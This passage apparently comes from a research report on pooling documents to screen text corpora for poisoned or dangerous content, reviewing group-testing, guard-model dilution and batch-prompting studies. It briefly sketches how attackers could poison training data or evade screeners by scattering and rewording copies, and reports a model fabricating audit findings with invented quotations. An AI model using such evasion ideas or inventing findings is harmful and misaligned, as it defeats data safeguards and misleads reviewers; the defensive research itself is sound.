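| Jerusalem, pools of eight | 1.7% | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Galicia, pools of about 16 on average | 0.64% | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Cornell, pools of five | 0.71% | 1.15 | 1.01 |
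| Schools, pools of about ten | 0.16% | 1.13 | 1.01 |

A German university hospital used two pooling rules, but their results are hard to compare. *Simple Questionnaires to Improve Pooling Strategies for SARS-CoV-2 Laboratory Testing* reports that random pooling took 0.27 tests per person, while pooling people whom a questionnaire had classed as low-risk took 0.09. Prevalence was 3.4% in the first group and 0.1% in the second, so the second would have needed far fewer tests under any pooling rule. The hospital also tested people individually if the questionnaire classed them as high-risk. The questionnaire therefore acted as a simple filter before pooling, and these results don't show how many tests grouping related people would save.

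None of these programmes randomly assigned samples to household or mixed pools, and the direct comparisons are simulations. Baccini, Rocco and colleagues (2021), in *Pool testing on random and natural clusters of individuals*, simulated 10,000 people at 1% prevalence with pools of ten. Random pooling put positives in 96 pools on average. When the pools were natural groups, and those with an infection had 2.24 positives on average, only 45 pools contained any. Ignoring test errors, that would reduce the tests needed from 19.6% to 14.5% of the number for individual testing. Zhong, Ni and Wang (July 2026), in *Optimal pooling strategies for respiratory virus testing*, also used simulated infections to study family pooling because they had no real infection data. Comess and colleagues cite the Jerusalem results as real-world support for pooling correlated samples. Those results remain the strongest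 such evidence, but they come from one laboratory and were compared only with a formula's predictions.

### What carries over to text

Arrival order can carry information about clusters, which is the most useful lesson for screening text. The Jerusalem laboratory benefited from this order without modelling who had infected whom. Pages from one website may sit together in a crawl, and one user's prompts may sit together in a log, so a screener could benefit somewhat from leaving them in order. Software can also sort texts by similarity, whereas Barak and colleagues had considerable logistical difficulty when they tried to estimate each person's risk before testing. Setting pool sizes from the previous week's results would also suit a prompt log, provided the screen finds enough positives to estimate prevalence.

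Infections also cluster more loosely than copies of a text should. Comess and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 55% of household contacts catch the virus. By the earlier rule, clusters that average m positives divide the number of tests by about √m. An average of 1.4, roughly the excess in Jerusalem, would save about 16% of the tests, while clusters of ten would save about two thirds.

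But prevalence in Jerusalem was about 17,000 times higher than one in a million, which makes false alarms look less important than they would be in a search for poisoned documents. A later programme at the same medical centre shows the difference. *Implementation of pooled saliva tests for universal screening of cCMV infection* (Merav, Ofek Shlomai and colleagues, 2024) describes screening newborns for a virus that babies can catch in the womb. The laboratory pooled 15,273 saliva samples, mostly in eights, and confirmed the infection in 3.4 of every 1,000 babies screened.

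In the newborn programme, 11 of the 76 positive pools (14.5%) contained no sample that tested positive on its own. In the Covid-19 programme, the share was 4% to 5%. Both programmes flagged about half a percent of clean pools, but false alarms made up a larger share of positive pools in the newborn programme because a smaller share of its pools contained positives. With the same false-alarm rate, pools of eight and one positive per million, more than 99% of flagged pools would be clean, and grouping the positives would save almost nothing.

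The price of a test also rises with the size of the pool, because a language model has to read every document in it. If the Jerusalem laboratory had paid by the sample, its pools of eight would have cost 9% more than individual testing, because it would have paid for every sample in the first round and again for the 9.3% it retested.

The Jerusalem laboratory could also predict the effect of dilution. It could calculate that pools of eight would add three cycles, then confirm this with a few hundred pools. There is no comparable law for how a language model's sensitivity changes as clean documents surround a dangerous one, so a screener would have to measure it for each model and pool size.

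Finally, an attacker might adapt to the way a screener forms its pools, which a virus does not do. If the screener pooled documents by arrival order, an attacker could publish copies on unrelated websites so that they arrived at different times. Sorting by similarity would bring those copies back together unless the attacker had reworded each one enough to escape the matching software.

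## Experiments that pool inputs inside a neural network

A laboratory can pool blood samples by mixing them. Pooling data requires some other operation, and the choice of operation determines how much computation a pooled test takes. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. A screener can combine several items at any point in the series, for example by averaging their numbers, and then run the remaining layers once for the whole pool.

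Suppose the layers before that point account for a share e of the network's computation. As a fraction of an individual test, a pooled test of k items then costs, per item,

e + (1 − e)/k

Merging the raw inputs makes e zero, which gives Dorfman's 1/k. Merging later lets the network extract the relevant features of each item first, but then the computation per item cannot fall below e, however large the pool.

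### Firearms among 48,800 images

*Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning* (Liang and Zou, 2020), the first demonstration, searched 48,800 images for firearms, which appeared in 0.1% of them, or about 50. It compared three ways of merging images into a pool. The simplest averaged their pixels. Feature merging ran the first fifth of the network's layers on each image separately, then kept the highest value of each resulting number across the pool. Tree merging combined images in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, with more layers between the mergers. Liang and Zou trained each network further on pools labelled by whether they contained a firearm, and retested the images in flagged pools with the original network.

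The table shows their two-round results. The last two columns are derived from their test counts.

| Merging method | Pool size | Recall | Computation relative to individual testing | Pools flagged | Share of clean pools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 4 | 64% | 38.7% | 1,666 | 13% |
| Features | 8 | 100% | 36.5% | 282 | 4% |
| Features | 16 | 100% | 39.9% | 393 | 11% |
| Tree | 4 | 100% | 36.4% | 177 | 1% |
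| Tree | 8 | 100% | 31.8% | 401 | 6% |
| Tree | 16 | 100% | 46.1% | 786 | 25% |

Averaging the pixels of four images missed more than a third of the firearms, while the other methods found them all. Because the collection had only about 50 firearms, a method that found them all could still have a true sensitivity of about 94%.

Feature merging can save only so much computation because the early layers must still process every image separately. With pools of 16, retests took about 13% as much computation as testing every image individually, and the pooled tests took about 27%. If the early layers account for a fraction e of the network's computation, then e + (1 − e)/16 = 0.27, so e is about 0.22. Even with enormous pools and no retests, feature merging would therefore need about 22% as much computation as individual testing.

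### What caused the retests

With tree merging and pools of 16, the network ran 15,626 tests, of which 3,050 were pooled tests. The other 12,576 were retests, enough to cover every input in 786 pools. At most about 50 of those pools could have contained a firearm, so at least about 736 were false alarms. Retesting the false alarms took about half of all the computation.

Clustering the firearm images would have saved very little computation. Fifty images need at least four pools of 16, so perfect clustering would have removed about 46 flagged pools and 736 retests, lowering the relative computation from 46.1% to 44.6%.

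Larger pools also caused more false alarms than the earlier model predicts. If each clean image set off its pool independently, doubling the pool size would at most double the false-alarm rate. With tree merging, each doubling raised the rate about fivefold, from 1% to 6% to 25%.

Most of these false alarms came from mixing the images. After the retests, 0.08% of clean images, or about 39, were still wrongly flagged. Even if each was in a different pool, at least 95% of the falsely flagged pools contained no image that the individual test would have flagged. Grouping images that individually resemble firearms would therefore have saved few retests.

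Grouping near-duplicates of every kind might have saved many more, but the experiment used random pools and did not test this. The maximum of identical numbers is that same number, so the later layers receive the same input from a pool of exact copies as from a single image. By this reasoning, a pool of 16 made up of four groups of four near-copies should behave much like a pool of four, which had a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, tree merging with pools of 16 would need about 23% as much computation as individual testing, half of what it actually needed. This gain would come mostly from duplicates among the harmless images, so only a collection with many such duplicates would benefit.

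Liang and Zou also reduced the computation caused by false alarms by splitting flagged pools into smaller pools before testing images individually. With tree merging and pools of 16, this cut the total computation to 26.4%. The first round accounts for about 20 of those percentage points, so clustering the firearms could have saved only part of the remaining six. The network could also store each image's early-layer results and reuse them in later rounds.

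### Counting positives instead of detecting them

A network can also estimate how many positives a pool contains. Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023) trained one to do this for pools of eight images in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*. For every 100 images, they formed 50 overlapping pools, with each image in four of them. They then used an algorithm from compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals that are mostly zero from a few measurements, to search for a small set of positives that fitted the 50 estimated counts.

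The early layers run only once per image, however many pools the image joins. With the same e of 0.22, the formula gives 0.22 + 0.78 × 50/100, or 61% of the computation of individual testing, which matches the measured figure. The amount of computation does not depend on prevalence, because the method has no second round. Clustering the positives therefore cannot reduce it, and a large cluster within one batch of 100 might make the counts harder to decode.

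Dorfman's procedure was faster when positives were rare. The table gives the time Ghosh and colleagues needed to screen a million images drawn repeatedly from a smaller test set.

| Prevalence | Individual testing | Dorfman, pools of eight | Counts from overlapping pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,899 seconds | 2,081 seconds | 3,004 seconds |
| 3% | 5,899 seconds | 2,925 seconds | 2,991 seconds |
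| 10% | 5,899 seconds | 4,315 seconds | 2,984 seconds |

The overlapping pools were more sensitive than Dorfman's procedure. If Dorfman's procedure misses a positive pool, it loses every positive in it, while the decoder can use each image's other three pools to correct the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues note that missed pools are more common at low prevalence, when most positive pools contain a single firearm. This fits the assumption in *Correlation Improves Group Testing* that a pool with several positives is easier to detect, and it suggests that clustering would raise sensitivity in a network too.

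Clustering duplicates would hardly reduce the number of tests. The network flagged 2% of clean pools, so at 0.1% prevalence about 2% of images needed a retest because of false alarms and 0.8% because of real firearms. Perfect clustering could lower the 0.8% only to 0.1%, a small reduction given that the whole procedure takes 35% as long as individual testing.

False alarms were more common in a second experiment, where the network had to detect off-topic images of kinds absent from its training data. It flagged 11% of clean pools. At 0.1% prevalence, Dorfman's procedure then took 59% as long as individual testing. A search for poisoned text may be closer to this case, since an attacker can choose a form of poison absent from the screener's training data.

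Tree merging also did less well on Ghosh and colleagues' firearm images. They found its accuracy poor and used feature merging instead. The best results in the earlier experiment may therefore not carry over even to another set of firearm images.

### Testing groups through the model they train

Another way to test a pool is to train a model on it and examine the result. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends an update to a central server, and a protocol called secure aggregation can hide the individual updates and reveal only their combination. This protects privacy, but it also hides a participant who is poisoning the model.

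In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) arranged 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four. The server received one combined model per group, measured its accuracy on a small validation set, and clustered the models by accuracy and a one-number summary of their weights. It treated the most accurate cluster as free of attackers, then used the overlaps between groups to infer which participants were probably malicious and excluded them.

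In one test, five of the 15 participants labelled pictures of horses as deer. Without a defence, the shared model mistook nearly 40% of horses for deer. One rule for identifying attackers reduced this to 18.32%. A second rule, which more readily excluded honest participants, reduced it to 5.32% but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The group tests gave the wrong result about 9% of the time in this kind of attack, and about 20% of the time on a set of skin images where participants held very different data. Some honest participants in the skin-image experiment looked like attackers because their data was unusual enough to harm the model.

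The experiment was designed to protect privacy rather than to save money. A third of the participants were malicious, and at that prevalence Dorfman's procedure no longer saves tests. But the experiment shows that a pooled test can detect poison by its effect on a model. A screener could divide a corpus into pools, train a small model on each and compare how the models behave. Training on a document takes more computation than reading it with the same model, so this would save money only if the trained models were much smaller than the model that would otherwise read the text.

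The screener would also need to know which behaviour to check. The label-swapping attack lowered accuracy on horses, which the server could measure, but poison that acts only when a secret phrase appears might not change any ordinary measure.

### Merging texts

Liang and Zou left text data for future work. The closest experiments with language models use data multiplexing, which merges several inputs, runs the network once, and separates the output into one answer per input. If multiplexing worked without errors, a screener would need no second round of tests.

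An early system called DataMUX merges texts word by word, or more exactly token by token, a token being a word or piece of a word. As *ConcatPlexer* (2023) explains, it transforms the vector for each input with a different fixed matrix and then averages the results:

h = (φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ))/n

The different matrices act as labels that help the network distinguish the inputs. *MIMONets* (2023) similarly uses keys to place each input in a nearly separate part of the vector space.

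These systems usually require training the whole network, which is expensive for a large language model. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *RevMUX*, instead kept the language model fixed and trained small additions to it. The first few layers process each text separately. A reversible step then combines two texts with vectors i₁ and i₂ into

o₁ = i₁ + F(i₂) and o₂ = i₂ + G(o₁)

where F and G are small trained networks. The remaining layers process o₁ and o₂ together as one input. Subtracting G and then F from the output gives a separate result for each text. Xu and colleagues applied this to three kinds of language model, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and report satisfactory accuracy on tests of sentiment, paraphrase and inference.

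Merging more inputs generally lowers accuracy. In *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025), an image classifier was right 97.01% of the time with two merged inputs and 93.09% with eight. An error rate of 7% would be far too high for a final verdict at a prevalence of 0.1%, because wrong flags could outnumber real positives by about 70 to one. It might be acceptable for a first round if few of the errors are missed positives. None of these experiments searched for rare items, so they don't show how many positives a first round would miss.

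### Sums of embeddings

Texts are easier to pool as embeddings, because embeddings are vectors and can be added together. Pooled embeddings suit a search for items that resemble a known example, such as copies of a poisoned document that a screener has already found. The individual test measures the similarity between the example and one item by taking the inner product of their vectors. The pooled test instead uses the inner product of the example's vector and the sum of the vectors in a pool.

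Iscen, Furon and colleagues (2014), in *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces*, worked out how this test degrades in larger pools. If the vectors have length 1, d dimensions and random directions, an unrelated pool of n gives a score that varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(n/d). A pool containing a match with similarity α gives a score that varies around α by almost the same amount. When the collection contains no match, the relative cost of the search is

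1/n + f(n)

where f(n) is the false-alarm rate for pools of n. This is Dorfman's formula with only the false alarms left.

If vectors have 1,000 dimensions, a match has similarity 0.9, and the threshold misses 1% of matches, false alarms are negligible in pools of ten. The search then makes 10% as many comparisons as checking every vector. The best pool size is about 33, which reduces comparisons to 3.4%. With pools of 100, the test flags about 30% of clean pools, and comparisons rise to 31%. Dilution in this idealised case is as predictable as it was for the virus in Jerusalem. Pooling works less well on real vectors than in theory, and Iscen and colleagues attribute this to real vectors using fewer dimensions in practice than they nominally have.

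If clustering puts n identical vectors in one pool, the pool's score is exactly n times the score of one vector, whether or not that vector matches the example. Dividing by n therefore gives the same score as testing one vector alone, with no dilution and no added false alarms. For vectors that are similar but not identical, Iscen and colleagues show that matching pools become easier to tell from the rest as the vectors in each pool become more alike.

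The experiment used 97.6 million image vectors and grouped similar ones within batches of 100,000. The search was as accurate as checking every vector but needed only 12% as many comparisons. Ten of those percentage points were unavoidable because each query had to be compared with one sum for every ten vectors. The other two were about two million comparisons with individual vectors, although each query had only 11.4 matches on average. Even if every match had been in a different pool of ten, checking those pools would have taken only about 114 comparisons. The number of individual comparisons therefore depended mainly on how well the test rejected clean pools, rather than on how few pools contained the matches.

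Uneven clusters can undo some of the benefit, since a match in a huge cluster forces the screener to check everything in it. In a comparison on a million images, a standard clustering method produced very uneven pools and required an average of 26% of the work of an exhaustive search, with a standard deviation of 51%. The paper's own method averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 1%.

*Group Testing for Accurate and Efficient Range-Based Near Neighbor Search* (Shah, Mittal and Rajwade, 2023) describes a pooled test that cannot miss a match if no vector contains a negative number. A pool's score is the sum of its members' similarities to the query. None of these similarities can be negative, so if the sum is below the threshold, every member must be below it too. The method repeatedly halves the pools that exceed the threshold. On a million ImageNet pictures, it found every match and took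 4.9 milliseconds per query, compared with 1,276 for checking every picture.

False alarms still occur because many slight similarities can add up. With a threshold of 0.8, sixteen pictures with a similarity of 0.05 each are enough to flag a pool. On 500,000 pictures of faces, which resemble each other more, the same method took 98.8 milliseconds instead of 800. Documents on one subject might behave more like the faces.

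Engels, Coleman and Shrivastava (2021), in *Practical Near Neighbor Search via Group Testing*, avoid sums because an average can resemble the example when no member does. Their pools instead store hashes of the members, using hash functions that often give similar items the same hash. The test checks whether enough of the example's hashes appear in the pool. Their method answered queries on web addresses, genomes and image embeddings up to ten times faster than leading alternatives. However, *Scaling Group Testing Similarity Search* reports that earlier versions of such methods examined too large a fraction of very large image collections.

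In a text screen, pooling embeddings saves only the steps that use the least compute. Computing an embedding takes far less GPU time than calling a large model, and comparing two finished embeddings takes even less. These methods could help a screener find more copies of a known danger quickly, but they don't replace the large-model call needed to recognise a new one.

### Several texts in one prompt

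The simplest way to pool text is to put several documents in one prompt and ask a language model whether any of them is dangerous. The model then has to read all of them. Suppose the instructions take a tokens and each document takes b. A prompt with k documents has a + kb tokens, so each document costs

b + a/k

compared with a + b for an individual test. The formula has the same shape as the one for merging inside a network, with the document playing the part of the early layers. Only the instructions are shared, so pooling can never save more than a/(a + b) of the tokens. With 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per document, the limit is one third.

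Adding the retests gives

relative cost = (b + a/k)/(a + b) + P(pool is flagged)

For a perfect test at 0.1% prevalence, the best pools hold about 18 documents and use 70% as much compute as individual testing. Reading each document once accounts for 67 of those percentage points, so putting positives in the same pools can save less than four points, however tightly they cluster.

Pooling saves more when the items are short and the instructions are long. If a safety policy takes 2,000 tokens and each user prompt takes 50, pooling can save at most 98% of the tokens. At 0.1% prevalence, pools of about 31 would use 9% as many tokens as individual tests, if the model could still find one bad prompt among 31.

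Much of this saving is available without pooling. A server can store the computation for the instructions and reuse it for every document, a technique called prompt caching. If reusing a stored token takes a tenth as much computation as processing a new one, the 500-token instructions add the equivalent of 50 new tokens to each individual test. Pooling 1,000-token documents could then save at most 50/1,050, or about 5%. The formula also counts all tokens equally, although the computation per token grows somewhat in longer prompts.

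### Sending copies as differences

The earlier idea of testing only the passages that differ from a representative also lowers the token count of a pooled prompt, which then holds one full document and a list of differences for each copy. If a cluster has m members and each list takes d tokens, the relative cost before retests is

(a + b + (m − 1)d) / (m(a + b))

The table uses clusters of ten, with 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per document.

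| What the prompt contains | Tokens per document | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated documents | 1,050 | 70% |
| Ten copies, each differing by 500 tokens | 600 | 40% |
| Ten copies, each differing by 200 tokens | 330 | 22% |
| Ten copies, each differing by 50 tokens | 195 | 13% |
| One representative, copies not tested | 150 | 10% |

Testing only one representative from a cluster of lightly edited copies could miss a lone poisoned copy. Checking every difference as well adds only three percentage points to the work. Clustering saves far more this way than it did by reducing retests, and it saves work on harmless clusters as well as dangerous ones. It would save little in a corpus where most documents are unique.

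The method assumes that the model can judge an edit from a list of differences. An attacker might spread a dangerous instruction over several small edits that each look harmless. To guard against this, one could apply the edits and send the model the full text of any copy with many scattered changes, but the model would then have more text to read.

Caching can allow each copy to be tested separately for a similar amount of new text. Most language models process text from left to right, so a server can reuse the stored computation for a passage whenever everything before it is identical. If ten copies first differ halfway through, the server processes the instructions and the shared half once, then the second half of each copy. This averages 600 tokens per document, 40% of the number needed without caching. An edit in the opening sentence would remove nearly all of the benefit.

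Putting the differences last avoids that problem, because the server can store the instructions and one full document, then process each copy's list of changes separately from that point. If stored tokens were free, this would take 195 tokens per document, the same as the pooled prompt, but it would give ten separate verdicts and need no second round. If each stored token cost a tenth as much as a new one, the total would be equivalent to 330 new tokens per document, or 22%. The pooled prompt would then be nine percentage points cheaper before retesting, and it would remain cheaper overall if it flagged fewer than about 9% of clusters.

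## Experiments in which a language model reads many items at once

Language models miss dangerous text when it is mixed with harmless text, much as an assay misses a weak sample that has been diluted. The problem can be severe in small models trained to detect unsafe content. Larger models handle long prompts better, but in most tests of them the items to be found are common, so the results are poor evidence about finding one bad document among hundreds. Nobody seems to have directly compared clustered and random pools of text.

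### One dangerous text in a long prompt

Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, provide the nearest thing to a pooled test of text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. Each short text from public safety benchmarks was surrounded with Wikipedia passages until the input reached a set length, from 256 to 32,768 words. The guard then gave one verdict on the whole input.

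The guards flagged 76% of the inputs that contained a dangerous text at 256 words, but only 25% at 32,768 words. The rate for the most robust guard, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, fell from 84% to 69%, while the rate for ShieldGemma-9B fell from 41% to zero. With filler from real chatbot conversations, which is closer to a prompt log, the average rate for six of the guards fell from 69% to 27%.

Adding filler both lengthens the input and makes the dangerous text a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues also filled whole inputs with copies of the dangerous text, and recall fell only from 85% to 68% as the inputs got longer. Length alone therefore lowers recall somewhat, which agrees with *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du, Tian and colleagues, and with tests of 18 models by Chroma, a database company. Dilution lowers recall more.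 At the greatest length, the guards detected 68% of the inputs made of copies but only 25% of those with a single dangerous text.

An input made entirely of copies is an extreme clustered pool, so this is the best available evidence that clustering would make dangerous text easier for a language model to detect, but it overstates the effect of ordinary clusters. Filling 32,768 words with a 100-word text takes more than 300 copies, while ten copies would make up only 3% of the input. The copies were also exact, and Chen and colleagues did not test inputs filled with copies of a harmless text. Repetition itself might lead a guard to flag an input, in which case harmless clusters would cause false alarms.

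At 32,768 words, the guards wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless inputs on average, a figure that includes some unreadable answers. Some of the harmless texts came from benchmarks designed to look dangerous, so ordinary documents should cause fewer false alarms. But at 12%, grouping rare positives together would save almost no tests.

The best remedy was to undo the pooling. Chen and colleagues cut each long input into pieces, tested the pieces separately and flagged the input if the guard flagged any of them. For inputs of 32,768 words, using 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score of six guards from 40 to 78. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.) Leaving 256-word inputs whole worked better than splitting them, so the best pool for these guards is about one short document.

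The guards also detected dangerous prompts more often at the start or end of an input than in the middle. The gap was 7 percentage points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. Most documents in a large pool are in the middle. If a suspicion score for each document takes little compute, a screener could use it to put the most suspicious documents at the start or end.

In *GOLD PANNING*, Byerly and Khashabi (2025) use position in this way to find the documents relevant to a question. They first measure how often a model cites a document correctly and incorrectly at each position. The model then reads the whole collection repeatedly. After each round, the software updates the probability that each document is relevant and moves the most likely ones to the most reliable positions. This took 30% to 65% fewer queries than shuffling the documents and taking a majority vote. But the model rereads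 every document in each round, so the method would use more tokens than testing each document once, unless the instructions are much longer than the documents.

### Harmful sentences in a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the share of harmful text in a prompt from 5% to 50%. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on three datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Each prompt was a numbered list mixing harmful and harmless sentences, and the model had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. Prompts were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or about 20 to 200 sentences. The researchers ran every setting 128 times with different sentences.

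When the models read one comment at a time, they recognised 94% to 98% of toxic comments and 71% to 90% of hate speech. They also flagged many harmless sentences, and fewer than half of the comments they called toxic were toxic.

Recall was lower in long prompts than for single sentences, and it fell further as the prompts grew. It rose as the harmful share increased from 5% to 50%. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer inputs than Llama 3, showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. In 1,500-token prompts that were a quarter harmful, recall was generally highest when the harmful sentences were in the first third and lowest when they were in the last, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the datasets. Ghorbanpour and Fraser plot these results as curves without giving numerical values, so their study supports the direction of each effect but not a formula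 for dilution.

Recall rose with the share of harmful sentences, which fits the theorem that clustered pools are at least as sensitive as random ones when positives are rare. The theorem assumes that a test detects a pool more easily when positives make up more of it. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the model had to identify which sentences were harmful, not whether there were any. The harmful sentences were also unrelated to each other, and adding more of them raised prevalence, whereas clustering rearranges a fixed number of positives.

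Recall could have risen without any improvement in detection. In long prompts, the models flagged a share of sentences close to the true harmful share. A model that flagged the right number of sentences but chose them at random would find, on average, 5% of the harmful ones when 5% of sentences are harmful, and half of them when half are. Its recall and precision would both rise tenfold. The real models were not choosing at random, but this effect may explain some of the measured rise.

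This ability to estimate the amount of harmful text is encouraging for pooling, because a pooled test only needs to detect whether any is present. The study may therefore underestimate how well the same models would do at Dorfman's first stage. It can't confirm this, because every prompt contained harmful sentences, leaving no clean pools on which to measure false alarms. The models are also small and, by late 2026, old.

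### Newer models and batch prompting

Evidence on stronger models comes mostly from batch prompting, in which a model receives several items together and answers separately for each. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. Six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, while token costs fell by more than 80%. With 1,000 tweets per prompt, most models lost 5 to 9 points on the yes-or-no question of whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation.

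These results are encouraging, but 59% of the tweets were relevant, and accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that stopped finding positives altogether would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so a drop of less than two points would not rule out that failure.

In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct the grammar of up to 120 sentences at once. As the number of sentences grew, these models made fewer wrong corrections but missed more errors. The share of sentences that Gemini left untouched rose from 34% to 51%. The combined score barely changed because it gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections. For a first-stage screen, avoiding misses matters more, because a retest can clear a false alarm but a missed pool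 is never retested.

The difficulty of the items also matters. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked individually, then put several in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. Over the full set of questions, with six per prompt, it fell by only 0.9 points. Across the models in the study, accuracy fell mainly on questions that needed long reasoning and did not fall on simple factual questions. Pooling may therefore reduce detection of blatant weapon instructions less than detection of a subtle poison that takes thought to recognise.

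Li and colleagues trace the losses to how much the models reason. With k questions in a prompt, the reasoning on each one shrank to about k^(−0.54) of its usual length in the median case, or 29% with ten questions. This adds a saving that the earlier token formula left out. Suppose a model reads 500 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token document, then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If a pooled test behaves like a batch, a pool of ten needs

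1,000 + 500/10 + 1,000 × 0.29 = 1,340 tokens per document

or 54% of the 2,500 tokens for an individual test, before any retests. Without the reasoning, the figure was 70%. The saving comes from thinking less about each document, so it may cost sensitivity on the hardest ones. It was also smaller for Claude Opus 5, which wrote only 18% fewer tokens per question with six in a prompt.

The same model tended to fail on the same questions however they were grouped. The correlation in which questions were affected was 0.81 between batch sizes for one model, but only 0.24 between different models. If a pooled test behaves the same way, scattering copies of a dangerous text over many pools gives a screener few extra chances to find it. A second round of pooled tests should therefore use a different model rather than only regrouping the texts.

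Other studies disagree about how many items a model can handle in one prompt, so a screener can't assume that a pool size that worked for another task is safe. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3 models held up below about 16 news items or eight maths problems per prompt, then dropped sharply in larger batches. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the configurations tested, although performance declined markedly at 1,000 texts per prompt.

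Some failures in these experiments come from how the model formats its output rather than how it reads the items. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in one batched labelling task. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), accuracy was steady from 10 to 50 items per prompt, but the failure rate rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. A pooled test should avoid many of these failures because it needs only a single yes or no, not a correctly ordered list of labels.

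Even strong models may be unreliable on very large pools. The one-in-a-million search called for pools of 1,000 documents, which is a million tokens if each document has 1,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March blog post, compares models on a retrieval test with eight hidden items. Near a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 37% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 25%. Newer models may do better, but a screener would need to test them at this length before trusting a negative result on 1,000 documents.

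### A collapse that batch size does not explain

*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a student project at the University of North Texas, tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find errors planted in academic papers. Each paper had three: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". The model found 60% of the errors in what the study calls small batches and 2.8% in large ones. In the large batches it also reported errors that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and supposed quotations.

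The sizes of the batches make this hard to read as an effect of batch size.

| Papers in the batch | Number of batches | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 3 | 1 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 7 | 1 | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| 8 | 6 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

The large-batch test covered 48 papers, but in six batches of only eight. Batch size is very unlikely to have caused the collapse, because that would mean adding an eighth paper cut recovery from 71% to about 3%, even though the batch of seven had done better than the batch of three.

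Failed retrieval is a better explanation, because the model received links and had to fetch the papers itself. If it could not open them, it had nothing to search and might have invented errors in the expected style. Parekh and colleagues name this as the main weakness of their design and recommend repeating the test with the text in the prompt. They also ran each condition only once. Even with a single paper, the model once missed all three planted errors and reported six others, which nobody checked.

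The invented findings matter for pooling, whatever caused them. A screener can ask the model to quote the passage that led it to flag a pool, then use software to check that the passage exists. This adds almost no computation and would have rejected the squirrel and the toaster before any retests. A model that never receives the documents and answers that all of them are safe is more dangerous, because Dorfman's procedure would then clear the whole pool. Putting a known dangerous text in some pools, as laboratories do with control samples, would reveal this failure and also give a running estimate of sensitivity.

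### The missing experiment

A direct test would screen the same documents twice with the same model, once in random pools and once in clustered pools. Pool size, prevalence and document length would be identical, so neither extra positives nor longer prompts could explain a difference. The model would answer only whether each pool contained anything dangerous, then test each document in the flagged pools individually.

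A fairly small experiment could use pools of 30 drawn from 120,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, including 120 dangerous clusters of ten near-duplicates. This 1% prevalence is higher than in most real searches, but it provides enough positives to count. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, 120 clusters in each arrangement are enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 70% from one of 85% (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). The calculation counts clusters, not individual documents, because a model may treat all the copies of a text alike. The model would read about 120 million tokens in each first round, which would cost about $120 at a dollar per million.

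The table shows the results a perfect test would produce if each dangerous cluster were in a separate pool with 20 harmless documents. It assumes 500 tokens of instructions and no reasoning or caching.

| | Random pools | Clustered pools |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled tests | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Pools containing positives | about 1,040 | 120 |
| Individual retests | about 31,200 | 3,600 |
| Tests, relative to individual testing | 29% | 6% |
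| Tokens, relative to individual testing | 94% | 71% |

Real results would differ because the model would miss some pools that contain dangerous text and flag some that don't, so the experiment must report both recall and the number of tokens used, including all reasoning tokens. It should measure recall as the share of dangerous documents found and as the share of clusters in which at least one document was found.

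The random arrangement would also contain about 2,960 clean pools. If the model flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The extended version of Dorfman's formula could then use the sensitivity and false-alarm rate to predict the number of tests needed at much lower prevalence, without screening a billion documents. Running pools of 10 and 100 as well would show how quickly sensitivity falls as pools get larger.

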